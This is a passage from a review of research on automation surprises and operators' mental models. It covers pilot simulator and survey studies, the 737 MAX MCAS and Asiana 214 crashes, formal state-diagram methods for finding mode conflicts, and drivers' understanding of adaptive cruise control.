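Twenty pilots were asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. During takeoff, the autothrottle automatically moves the thrust levers forward to takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls them back below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. From 64 knots on, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, apply reverse thrust and brake, without mentioning the autothrottle. When asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three of the 16 realised they had left this out, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back just in case.

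Sarter and Woods concluded that 13 of the pilots did not understand what the autothrottle does during takeoff, and that three knew but failed to apply it, an example of inert knowledge. The other four gave the right procedure, though one thought it was simply standard practice and did not know the reason for it. None of the pilots had to stop the aircraft. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by force, but a pilot who does not expect the levers to move may not be holding them.

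Leaving approach mode was also difficult. In this mode the aircraft follows two radio beams down to the runway, the localizer for direction and the glideslope for height. If a controller suddenly tells the pilots to turn away from other traffic, they have to get out of the mode quickly. There were three ways to do this once the aircraft had captured both beams:

- press the takeoff/go-around buttons,
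- turn off the autopilot and both flight directors (which display steering guidance), or
- retune the first navigation radio.

Three pilots knew all three ways, three knew two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven suggested at least one way that would work and at least one that would not. Their mistakes were sensible guesses, such as pressing the approach button again or choosing another mode. In an emergency, though, a pilot might have time to try only one method.

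The researchers also switched off the glideslope signal during the approach. The glideslope symbol and the steering bars vanished from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. This delay is hard to blame entirely on gaps in their knowledge, because a disappearing symbol does not attract attention the way a flashing light does.

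### What experience improved

The experienced pilots did better on some tasks, as this selection shows.

| Difficulty | Pilots finishing training (of 6) | Experienced pilots (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Using LNAV to follow a set bearing away from a radio beacon | 6 | 7 |
| Knowing what happens if the selected rate of climb is too high | 6 | 5 |
| Programming an intermediate descent | 5 | 0 |
| Entering a target but forgetting to engage a mode, at least once | 5 | 2 |
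| Engaging approach mode without first lowering the altitude window | 3 | 5 |

The groups are small, but experience seems to have helped most with tasks pilots do often. It helped less with remembering to lower the altitude window. The five experienced pilots who forgot were surprised when the aircraft did not descend, so even pilots with a thousand hours did not always apply the rule.

Experience also made pilots better at choosing a mode. When they had to follow the bearing at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots chose a mode on the panel, which was faster and let them keep their eyes up. Five of the other six chose LNAV, which meant typing in an invented point for the aircraft to fly towards. At 29,000 feet, where there was more time, most of the experienced pilots preferred to program a descent.

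A pilot can use the system skilfully in this way and still have serious gaps in understanding, because one familiar method is enough for most tasks. Pilots may not know about these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that surveys therefore underestimate the problem.

### Looking at the display without learning the mode

In principle, a pilot could make up for a missing rule by watching the annunciations. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design of a study that tested whether pilots do this. The researchers came from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, and included Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator for an hour while a device recorded where they looked, then took a test of their mental models. Three times, the experimenters displayed a false mode to see whether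 the pilot would notice.

The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the annunciations. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Sometimes they looked at an annunciation but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, citing an early report by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, states that pilots usually spend less than 5% of their looking time on the annunciations.

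This need not mean that pilots are careless. The Brazilian article also discusses work by Polson and Javaux, who found that most such lapses are not deliberate breaches of airline policy. When a pilot engages a mode, the thrust changes and the aircraft begins to move in a familiar way. Pilots learn to treat these cues as confirmation, and they are usually right, but two modes can feel the same at first. In the MD-88 simulator, a climb that would stop at 5,000 feet was probably hard to tell from one that would not until the aircraft reached that altitude.

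Mode annunciations change only occasionally, so spending a small share of looking time on them is not in itself a problem. Pilots need to look at the right moment, which requires knowing when a mode might change. It was therefore useful to combine eye tracking with a knowledge test, and the results pointed to both hard-to-read automation and gaps in pilots' knowledge of complex modes.

### Explaining five surprises

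Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which working automation did something unexpected. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. Every pilot explained the event just after takeoff, and half of them explained each of the others. The last column gives the percentage of pilots whose explanations of the event were all acceptable. (The abstract's range of 19% to 86% appears to give numbers of pilots instead of percentages.)

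| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the localizer beam and turned back from the other side | It met the beam too sharply to turn in time | 83.1% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | It had already begun capturing the previous altitude | 49.4% |
| Ignored a turn selected just after takeoff | The automation keeps the aircraft straight until it reaches a certain height | 48.3% |
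| Kept its heading after a change of runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29.2% |
| Missed altitude restrictions in a programmed descent | Its position, height and speed made them impossible to meet | 21.3% |

The first event is easy to explain because a pilot flying by hand could overshoot the beam for the same reason. The next two depend on rules with no equivalent in manual flight. To explain the last two, a pilot also needs to know how the computer stores and uses data that may not be on the screen. Mauro and colleagues conclude that pilots understand the automation less well as it gets more complex. This is plausible, but the five events differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to complexity.

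Changing the runway shows apparent non-determinism, behaviour that follows fixed rules but looks unpredictable because the operator cannot see what decides it. The same keystrokes work if the pilot enters them before reaching a point that both approaches share, but can fail after it. A pilot who does not know about the shared point may decide that the computer is unreliable.

Neither rank nor flight hours reliably predicted how well pilots explained the events, although the captains averaged 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418. The source of a pilot's training in automation made no reliable difference either. Pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable explained the events better. They may have found it predictable because they understood it.

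The scoring was fairly generous, since a pilot could get credit for naming the right cause without saying how it produced the behaviour. But some pilots may have been explaining events that could not happen on their own aircraft. The percentages are therefore a better guide to which events are hard than to how many pilots would cope with them in flight.

### How often surprises happen, and what pilots blame

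The best-known estimate of how often surprises happen comes from *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts's survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. It found that a pilot has about three a year, rarely with serious consequences. Of the most recent surprises that pilots described, 90% did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage. The Brazilian survey of 145 pilots in 2021 found an average of about two mode confusions a year, and fewer among more experienced pilots. Both surveys relied on volunteers' memories and could not count surprises that pilots never noticed.

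De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch answers to compare two theories. The first is that pilots trust the automation too much, which makes them less watchful. The second is that pilots are trying to make sense of a complex system and are surprised when it no longer fits their current understanding. De Boer and Dekker favour the second theory, partly because 59% of the pilots said the surprise had not changed their trust in the automation.

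The pilots gave "system malfunction" as a cause of 63% of the surprises, though they could choose more than one cause. De Boer and Dekker count this as evidence of poor understanding. They reason that a pilot might use the phrase if the equipment was broken, if its design was faulty, or if it worked as intended but the pilot had expected something else. They think the last is the most likely because aviation equipment has to meet strict standards.

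The pilots could be right about the malfunctions even if the equipment worked perfectly on more than 99% of flights. If they blame a malfunction for 63% of three surprises a year, that makes about two malfunctions a year. The pilots in the survey typically flew 28 times a month, or about 340 times a year, so real faults on only 0.6% of flights would account for every malfunction they reported.

The pilots' answers about trust support De Boer and Dekker better. If 63% blamed a malfunction and 59% lost no trust, at least 22% did both. Trusting a machine just as much after it broke would be odd, unless the pilots only meant by "malfunction" that it did something unwelcome, or they regard the occasional fault as normal.

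Brazilian pilots cited malfunction much less often than Dutch pilots did. They mentioned it 27 times, compared with 41 times each for high workload and poor awareness of modes, and 30 times for lack of knowledge about modes. But they were answering a question about mode confusion, which implies that the pilot was mistaken. The Dutch pilots described the last time they had thought something like "What is it doing now?", and a real fault could easily prompt that.

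Some of the malfunctions that pilots reported in the Dutch survey were probably misunderstandings, but the survey cannot show how many. To find out, researchers would have to compare the pilots' accounts with data recorded on the aircraft.

De Boer and Dekker also understate the importance of excessive trust. They report that pilots mentioned it in 38 cases, or 12%, but that is a percentage of the 315 causes the pilots gave. It is 21% of the 180 surprises, the total that De Boer and Dekker use to calculate the percentage for malfunctions. That makes it about as common as lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems, which they put at 19%.

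### How models form on the line

Pilots do much of their learning after formal training ends. Hutchins (2007), in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, followed pilots for their first 18 months on the Airbus A320, observing some of their flights and interviewing them at four stages. They first mastered the selected modes, in which the pilot sets each target directly. Their understanding of the managed modes, in which the computer takes its targets from the programmed route, was still changing at 18 months. Hutchins inferred this indirectly, from how often the pilots used various terms and which terms they used together, and only seven of the original 15 pilots gave the last interview. According to UC San Diego's *After 18 months in service*, pilots by then knew when to expect trouble from the automation but still lacked a clear and complete model of it.

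Pilots base some of their understanding of the automation on what they already know about flying. *Training Managed Descent Modes*, a report from the same project, quotes an A320 pilot who wanted to get down sooner and selected a higher speed. The engines sped up, but the aircraft descended no faster. The pilot was probably relying on the fact that, in many situations, lowering the nose to gain speed also makes the aircraft descend faster. In a managed descent, though, the automation raises or lowers the nose to stay on a calculated path, so it has to use thrust to gain speed.

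Pilots of the same aircraft can also organise their knowledge differently. UC San Diego describes a study that found three groups among Boeing 757 and 767 pilots. Some thought of the vertical modes by what they control, such as whether the nose controls the speed or the path. Others thought more about when to use the modes, such as in a climb or an approach.

Ordinary flying is a poor way to learn rules that rarely apply. A pilot who makes 340 flights a year will encounter a situation that arises once in 1,000 flights about once every three years, and the other pilot may be flying at the time. When the situation does arise, the display may not show why the automation acted as it did, and there is no instructor to ask.

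Pilots can also forget a rule they once knew because it rarely matters in practice. They normally lower the altitude window in time, so the simpler rule that the aircraft descends at the top of descent holds on nearly every flight, and the condition about the window is easy to forget. Similarly, the autothrottle's behaviour below 64 knots matters only if a pilot abandons a takeoff in its first few seconds. The simulator study doesn't show how many of the 13 pilots had forgotten this rule and how many had never learned it.

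### Knowledge or display

Researchers disagree about whether to improve pilots' knowledge or the automation itself. Mumaw, who worked for Boeing, wanted to improve both but expected training to help sooner, because new displays take longer to introduce. Mumaw thought courses taught pilots how to operate the automation but neglected why and when to use each mode. Mauro and colleagues also emphasise training, because they think the automation has to be complex to do its job. They want pilots to know what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its targets are, and what it does when it reaches or misses them.

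The A320 pilots' training could certainly have been better. An Airbus computer lesson introduced the managed descent with an approach to Cairo of a kind that most of these American pilots would never fly. It then covered an aircraft already past its top of descent before explaining how a normal descent works. Hutchins's team wrote a new lesson that began with the calculated path, then explained how the aircraft follows it, and left the exceptions until last. They hoped this would reduce surprises but reported no test of it. The evidence is better for practice at finding faults, which improved Dutch pilots' diagnoses in the experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues.

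Bender et al. (2025) expect new pilots from Generation Z to want training that makes heavy use of video, and suggest that growing up with so much technology may affect how much they rely on cockpit automation. The evidence for this concerns technology in general, so it is too early to say whether their mental models of the flight management system will be any better.

The case for changing the machine is that decades of training have not solved the problem. De Boer and Dekker quote an American industry safety group which concluded that training could improve but had not been able to eliminate these errors. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, suggest that the way aircraft move between modes may contribute to incidents. One VNAV mode, for instance, keeps the aircraft on its calculated descent path. If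 an unexpected wind pushes the aircraft more than 150 feet off the path and it cannot return without breaking its speed limits, the automation switches to a mode that holds the speed instead of the path. The Brazilian pilots named this second mode as hard to understand more often than any other. The computer displays a message that the aircraft needs more drag or thrust, but a warning before the switch would give the pilots more time.

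The two sides are partly arguing about the same failure. Sarter and Woods point out that weak feedback keeps pilots from discovering errors in their mental models, and that pilots with poor models do not know what to look for on the display. Pilots could therefore learn something from a better display on every flight, whereas they may forget a lesson on a rare rule before they need it. But a display helps only pilots who look at it, and a pilot abandoning a takeoff has no time to do so. If the autothrottle disconnected whenever a pilot pulled the levers back, the mistake that 16 of the 20 pilots made would be harmless. However, a pilot could then disconnect it by accidentally moving the levers.

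## The Boeing 737 MAX and Asiana 214: when the pilot's model and the machine's logic conflict

Most automation surprises do no harm, but in three crashes between 2013 and 2019 the automation did things that the pilots seem not to have understood. Two of the aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both an automated function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down before the crash. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The third aircraft, Asiana flight 214, was a Boeing 777 that hit a seawall at San Francisco in July 2013.

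### What MCAS did

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an aircraft's tail, and its angle pushes the nose up or down. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting this angle, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes how the 737 MAX is trimmed. Pilots can turn a hand wheel that cables connect to the stabilizer, or they can press thumb switches that run an electric motor. The flight control computer can also run the motor, through the autopilot, the speed trim system or MCAS.

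Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX feel and pitch like the previous generation of 737. MCAS pushed the nose down when the wing seemed to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on a single sensor to measure that angle, and on the Lion Air flight the sensor's readings were wrong.

The pilots did not know MCAS existed. Boeing had decided they did not need to know about it and left it out of the flight crew operations manual. Indonesian investigators concluded that the pilots had never learned how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). The pilots also had no way of knowing that MCAS worked only with the flaps up, that it could start again seconds after they had trimmed against it, or that it changed what happened when they pulled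 back on the column.

### Pulling back on the column

If a fault makes the motor run when it shouldn't, the stabilizer can force the aircraft into a dive or a stall. The 737 has a switch under the cockpit floor, at the base of the control column, to prevent this. It works as follows when the stabilizer is moving nose-down:

1. The pilot feels the nose drop and pulls back on the column.
2. If the autopilot is running the motor, the floor switch cuts the motor off and the stabilizer stops.
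3. If MCAS is running the motor, the computer has disabled the floor switch, so the stabilizer keeps moving.

Boeing made the exception because MCAS was meant to act while a pilot was pulling back, when the floor switch would have stopped it every time. But the exception broke a rule that had held on Boeing airliners for about 60 years, starting with the 707. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) quotes a review by aviation authorities which found that moving the column was enough to stop a runaway stabilizer on every earlier Boeing aeroplane. A pilot who expected the MAX to respond the same way had good evidence, but only from other aircraft.

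Barshi and colleagues use the switch as an example of apparent non-determinism. The computer follows fixed rules, and an engineer who knows which program is running the motor can predict what pulling back will do. The pilot feels the same push and makes the same movement in both cases, but the movement works in only one. The hand wheel turns with the stabilizer, so a pilot can see that the motor is running, but not which program is running it.

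Pilots do not need to know which program is moving the stabilizer if one remedy works for all of them. On the MAX, pilots could disconnect the stabilizer motor with a pair of cutout switches, a step included in the checklist for a runaway stabilizer. There is no evidence that the Lion Air crew opened that checklist or used the switches. They may not have recognised the problem as a runaway, because the stabilizer stopped moving whenever the captain pressed his thumb switch.

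### The Lion Air crew's 13 minutes

The crew were in difficulty before MCAS activated. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake continuously, a warning that the wings are about to lose lift. Seconds later, messages warned that the left and right instruments were showing different altitudes and airspeeds. The bad sensor was causing all of this, but the crew had to work out for themselves which side's readings to trust. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed and got no response. He then asked for the written checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding.

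When the crew retracted the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS, and it soon pushed the nose down. The captain ordered the flaps partly out again and retrimmed. MCAS could not act with the flaps out, and Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out. Somebody raised them again, and the published transcript includes no discussion of it. Because the crew did not know about MCAS, they could not recognise that extending the flaps had stopped it, which would have been a strong reason to leave them out.

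The captain then used his thumb switch to counter 21 MCAS activations, and the aircraft kept flying. Whatever he thought the fault was, his rule of trimming back each time was adequate, but he never said it aloud. After he handed over the controls, the first officer did not trim enough to cancel the next activations, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian crew should have known more about MCAS than the Lion Air crew did. Their airline had revised its MAX manuals after the Lion Air crash, and Barshi and colleagues write that the crew supposedly knew about the system and had refreshed their training in how to disable it.

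This crew did use the cutout switches. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* recounts that they first pulled back on the control column and pressed the thumb switches, but didn't press them long enough to cancel all the nose-down trim. After two MCAS activations they cut off the trim motor. This stopped MCAS, but the stabilizer was still partly nose-down and they could now move it only with the hand wheel. Air pressing on the stabilizer can make that wheel very hard to turn, and the pressure grows with speed. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the engines stayed at takeoff thrust.

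Knowing that MCAS exists and how to turn it off may not be enough. A pilot also needs to know that it is better to trim the nose back up before cutting off the trim motor, and why speed matters. The Lion Air captain did not know about MCAS but kept the aircraft in trim for longer than the Ethiopian crew did.

The investigators disagreed about this accident. The Ethiopian bureau named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the American and French safety agencies objected that the bureau's report ignored or suppressed flight-recorder information, and some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role than design and certification mistakes. This disagreement makes the flight a poor test of whether telling pilots about MCAS was enough.

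### Boeing's model of the pilots

Boeing's designers also made assumptions about the pilots. They expected pilots to respond to MCAS by pulling back and then quickly trimming away the force, as FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS* reports. According to the review that Satcom Guru quotes, pilots had to do both within three seconds. The assumption was not absurd, since the Lion Air captain did trim against MCAS repeatedly. But it failed for his first officer and for the Ethiopian crew, and a design that depends on pilots' responses has to work even when they respond slowly.

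After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it needs both sensors to agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and has a limited effect that pilots can always overcome with the control column. Pilots can therefore rely again on their old belief that pulling back will help, even if they are wrong about why it does. Boeing also promised to update its manuals and training.

### Asiana 214

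The 777's autothrottle moves the thrust levers to control engine power. It can usually keep the aircraft from getting too slow, but in a mode called HOLD it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. Roger Cox, an investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that Boeing added this mode for flexibility. On older aircraft, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily.

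The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) traces how the aircraft got into HOLD. The pilot flying was new to the 777, and the experienced captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor. They were landing by eye on a clear day and were too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that flies the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. Less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb.

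The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD. He, the instructor and a third pilot watching from behind all missed the change of mode. At 500 feet the plane was at the right speed, 137 knots, but it was slowing quickly with the engines at idle. The crew noticed at about 200 feet that they were low and slow. They did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, too late to prevent a crash that killed three passengers.

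According to the NTSB, the pilot had a "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic". NTSB investigator Bramble, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, said the pilot believed that the system would go back to controlling speed after he had moved the levers by hand, and that the autothrottle would "wake up" by itself if the aircraft got too slow. The autothrottle did have a wake-up feature, but it did not work in HOLD mode. NASA ASRS, which collects safety reports from pilots, warns that some autothrottles wake up in every mode and others do not, so a pilot could easily bring this belief from another aircraft.

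Another rule in the autothrottle's logic could have saved the flight. When the autopilot is off, turning off both flight directors (the steering displays) makes the autothrottle return to holding the speed. According to the NTSB's presentation on the accident, the 777 manuals did not mention this rule. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off on visual approaches and then turning the instructor's back on. This crew did roughly that, but the two switches were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots. Pilots who followed the habit could therefore have had this protection on one approach and lost it on the next without seeing why.

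### How the board divided the blame

The NTSB named four crew errors as the probable cause: the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, the crew did not watch the airspeed, and they were late to abandon the landing. It also listed five contributing factors. The first was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The others were poor communication about the automation, too little training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

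Only the second part of the probable cause depends on the pilot's mental model. Even with his false belief about the autothrottle, he could have landed safely if anyone had looked at the airspeed and pushed the levers forward. The board thought he would probably have done this himself if he had had more practice flying the 777 by hand. But a pilot who trusts the autothrottle to hold the speed has less reason to check it, so the false belief may also have contributed to the poor monitoring.

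Asiana blamed the autothrottle's design and a low-speed alert that came too late for recovery, while Boeing pointed to "numerous cues" that the crew could have seen and felt (AIN, 2014). Both companies could be right. The NTSB found that the alert's designers had intended it for cruise, where an aircraft has more height in which to recover.

### Running two state diagrams together

Engineers can look for conflicts like these before anyone flies the aircraft. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method that compares two state diagrams, one of the machine and one of what the user believes about it. The analyst starts both in matching states, applies the same event to each, and notes the resulting pair of states, then repeats this for every possible event and every new pair until no more appear. Any pair in which the user expects one thing and the machine does another could surprise the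 user.

The two diagrams need not be equally detailed. Degani and Heymann require only that the user's model be right about the distinctions that matter for the task. On Asiana 214, the distinction that mattered was whether the automation was controlling the speed.

A much simplified version of the 777's autothrottle has four states:

- SPEED: it moves the levers to hold the selected speed.
- CLIMB: it sets the thrust for a climb, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose.
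- HOLD: it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them.
- READY: it is inactive, but goes to SPEED if the aircraft gets too slow.

The NTSB's findings suggest that the Asiana 214 pilot's model of the autothrottle had only two states. The system controls the airspeed in "automatic", and the pilot temporarily overrides it in "by hand". In this model, the system returns to "automatic" when the pilot stops moving the thrust levers or the aircraft gets too slow.

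| Event | Machine | Pilot's model | Do they agree about speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | SPEED | Automatic | Yes |
| Pilot selects flight level change while below the set altitude | CLIMB | Automatic | Yes |
| Pilot disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers to idle | HOLD | By hand | Yes |
| Pilot stops moving the levers | HOLD | Automatic | No |
| Aircraft gets too slow | HOLD | Automatic | No |
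| Both flight directors are off together | SPEED | Automatic | Yes |

The first conflict is in the fourth row. In the pilot's model, the automation takes over again when the pilot lets go of the levers, but the machine does not respond to that action. A full search would also test low speed in READY, where the autothrottle does wake up, as the pilot expects. Experience with READY would therefore strengthen a belief that is wrong in HOLD.

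Engineers could remove the conflict in the fifth row by making low speed end HOLD. They would then need to run the whole comparison again, because a repair can introduce a new surprise. Rushby's model checker, the program that tried every sequence of events on the MD-88 autopilot, found that in the revised design, pressing the altitude hold button disarmed capture. When he fixed that, the program found that pressing the capture button again during levelling off disarmed capture, but the aircraft levelled off anyway. After one more change, the program found no further surprises.

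Rushby also simulated a forgetful pilot by letting the program reverse the pilot's belief about capture at any time, which caused many conflicts. These disappeared, at least for the pilot's own actions, when Rushby added a light that showed whether capture was armed and assumed that the pilot would check it before acting. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes a real autopilot with a less helpful display, which shows the same mode label whether the aircraft will stop at its assigned altitude or fly away from it.

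A more accurate mental model cannot by itself fix the problem with the column switch on the MAX. A pilot who knows everything about MCAS and feels the nose going down still cannot see whether the autopilot or MCAS is running the motor. Pulling back will stop the motor only if the autopilot is running it, so even with a correct model the pilot cannot predict whether pulling back will work. Barshi and colleagues suggest a clear display of the mode, an alert, or education. Education would have to teach an action that works in both cases, such as using the cutout switches.

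The method depends on the analyst's guess about what the user believes. Rushby argues that this matters less than it seems, because the aim is to find designs that a reasonable person could misunderstand. The method can't show how many pilots hold the assumed belief, or whether they would notice a light while busy with other tasks.

### What accident reports can show about beliefs

Using the same kind of diagram to explain a real accident is harder because the explanation depends on what this particular pilot believed, and flight recorders store actions and speech, not beliefs. The Lion Air captain agreed to raise the flaps, which is dangerous in an aircraft about to stall, so he may have decided that the stall warning was false. Barshi and colleagues make this inference but say that the transcript cannot confirm it. His trimming is just as ambiguous. He may have worked out that something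 kept pushing the nose down, or he may have been trimming out of habit, hardly aware of it while the column shook in his hands.

Stress can explain much of what happened without any false belief about MCAS. Fear and noise reduce the working memory people need to reason through a problem. The first officer did not answer and could not find a checklist, both signs of overload, before MCAS first activated. The Asiana pilot was also under strain. When investigators asked whether he had worried about landing by eye, he said he was "very concerned", according to Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013).

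The Asiana pilots survived, so investigators could interview them, which was impossible with the MAX crews. But pilots interviewed after a crash have a lot to lose and already know how the flight ended. A pilot who had not thought about the autothrottle during the approach might sincerely say afterwards that he had expected it to work.

Evidence from pilots who had not crashed is more convincing. The Asiana pilot's ground school instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to hold speed three times and "still didn't understand it", FlightGlobal reports. He considered it an anomaly, though the system was working as designed. A US government test pilot who flew the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, did not understand the feature either. If people with this much expertise misunderstood it, the Asiana pilot probably did too, so the explanation does not depend only on his memory.

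Hindsight makes it easy to overrate the one belief that would have changed the outcome. Anyone reading about Asiana 214 knows that the crew needed to look at the word HOLD on the display, but the crew were also dealing with the flaps, the descent and the runway ahead. Investigators look for causes that somebody can fix, and a hidden rule in the automation is easier to fix than a pilot's fear. The Indonesian agency KNKT opens its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on Lion Air 610 by warning that its reports serve only to improve safety and may mislead readers who use them for anything else.

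## Driver assistance: what names, manuals and experience teach drivers

Airline pilots take a course and pass a test on a new type of aircraft before they carry passengers in it. Anyone with an ordinary driving licence can buy or rent a car that steers itself on the motorway and use it the same day, without a course or a test. They rely on whatever beliefs they have picked up from the system's name, the salesperson, the manual or their last car.

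### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver chooses and slows the car when it gets too close to the vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, does both at once. With any of these systems, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, as IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* explains, the car monitors the road itself, but the driver must still stand by in case it asks for help. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund.)

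Some Level 2 systems require hands on the wheel. Others, such as Ford's BlueCruise, let drivers take their hands off on certain mapped highways but still require them to watch the road, and use a camera to check where they are looking.

The limits of these systems can be hard to guess. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how the adaptive cruise control in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E handles a stopped car.

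| Situation | Does the cruise control slow down? |
|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes to a stop in traffic | Normally, because the sensors have seen it moving |
| A car is already standing in the lane, and the Ford approaches at 50 mph | Yes, if the sensors are confident that it is a hazard |
| A car is already standing in the lane, and the Ford approaches at 75 mph | No |

Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary objects when the car is going faster than 65 mph, because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for a bridge is also dangerous. But a driver whose car has stopped smoothly in hundreds of traffic jams has good evidence that it brakes for stopped cars. Those jams would not show the driver that braking depends on whether the other car was moving when the sensors first detected it.

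The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph rule. The Ford also had a separate automatic emergency braking system. According to the manual, this system could detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach, though less well at night. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect this generation of emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle at night at highway speed. Even a driver who had read the whole manual would have had trouble working out this limit.

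### Three descriptions of one cruise control

In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, the psychologists Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems (2013) tested how much a first description of a system matters. They divided 51 people into three matched groups. One group read a correct description of an adaptive cruise control system, including the situations it could not handle. Another read an idealised description that left those situations out. The third read a description that included problems the system did not have. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway with the same system, three times in six weeks.

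The groups' beliefs moved closer together, towards those of the group with the correct description. People who had read the idealised version learned about the problems by running into them. Those who had read about problems that didn't exist never ran into them, and these beliefs tended to fade.

True warnings fade in the same way. A driver who reads that the cruise control can miss motorcycles, and then drives for months without coming up behind one, has the same experience as a driver who read a false warning. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 people new to the system drive the same route on real roads ten times in two months. Limits that the drivers did not experience tended to disappear from their mental models. Learning levelled off after the fifth trip, or about three and a half hours of driving,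 which is too little time to meet most of the rare cases.

The description also affected trust. In the simulator, trust grew steadily among people who had read the correct description. It also grew among those who had read about false problems, though from a lower start. Among those who had read the idealised version, trust started high and kept falling. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, concludes that trial and error is not enough without accompanying information. These findings give manufacturers a good reason to be candid, since knowing about a limit in advance does not seem to put drivers off. But more trust does not necessarily make drivers safer, because a driver whose trust falls after an unpleasant surprise may be watching the road more carefully.

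### Understanding and reaction time

Gaspar, Carney and colleagues at the University of Iowa tested whether drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control affects what they do when the system reaches a limit. *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance* compared people with strong and weak mental models in an advanced driving simulator. The drive included events that the system might not handle, such as a slow motorcycle, a work zone, a fast vehicle merging and a lead vehicle positioned off to one side. In most of these events, one or two vehicles were in the next lane, so drivers could not simply swerve.

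Drivers with strong mental models generally responded faster when the cruise control failed to detect something. Gaspar and colleagues think the others were slower because they were unsure what the system would do. This makes sense, because a driver who half expects the car to brake will wait to see whether it does, and at 70 mph the car travels about 100 feet each second.

Drivers' understanding of a system may also affect how they drive before anything goes wrong. *Advanced vehicle technology* studied 78 people in a simulator and found that, early on, those with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often during normal driving. So knowing more about the system did not make them complacent, at least at first.

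The comparison of reaction times did not isolate the effect of knowledge. The researchers used screening, training and exposure to the system to form the strong and weak groups, so the groups could have differed in other ways, such as general interest in cars. People in a simulator also know that researchers are watching, and probably expect something to happen.

In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied 26 people, some of whom already used the system in their own cars. When the cruise control failed, the users' reactions depended on their mental model of it but not on how much they trusted it. Their models were more accurate after the failure, so drivers evidently learn from failures, though outside a simulator a failure can be dangerous.

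### What a name suggests

Many people form beliefs about these systems before they use one. In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is entirely responsible). They rated steering, speed and monitoring separately. Several terms suggested a different division of work from their technical definitions.

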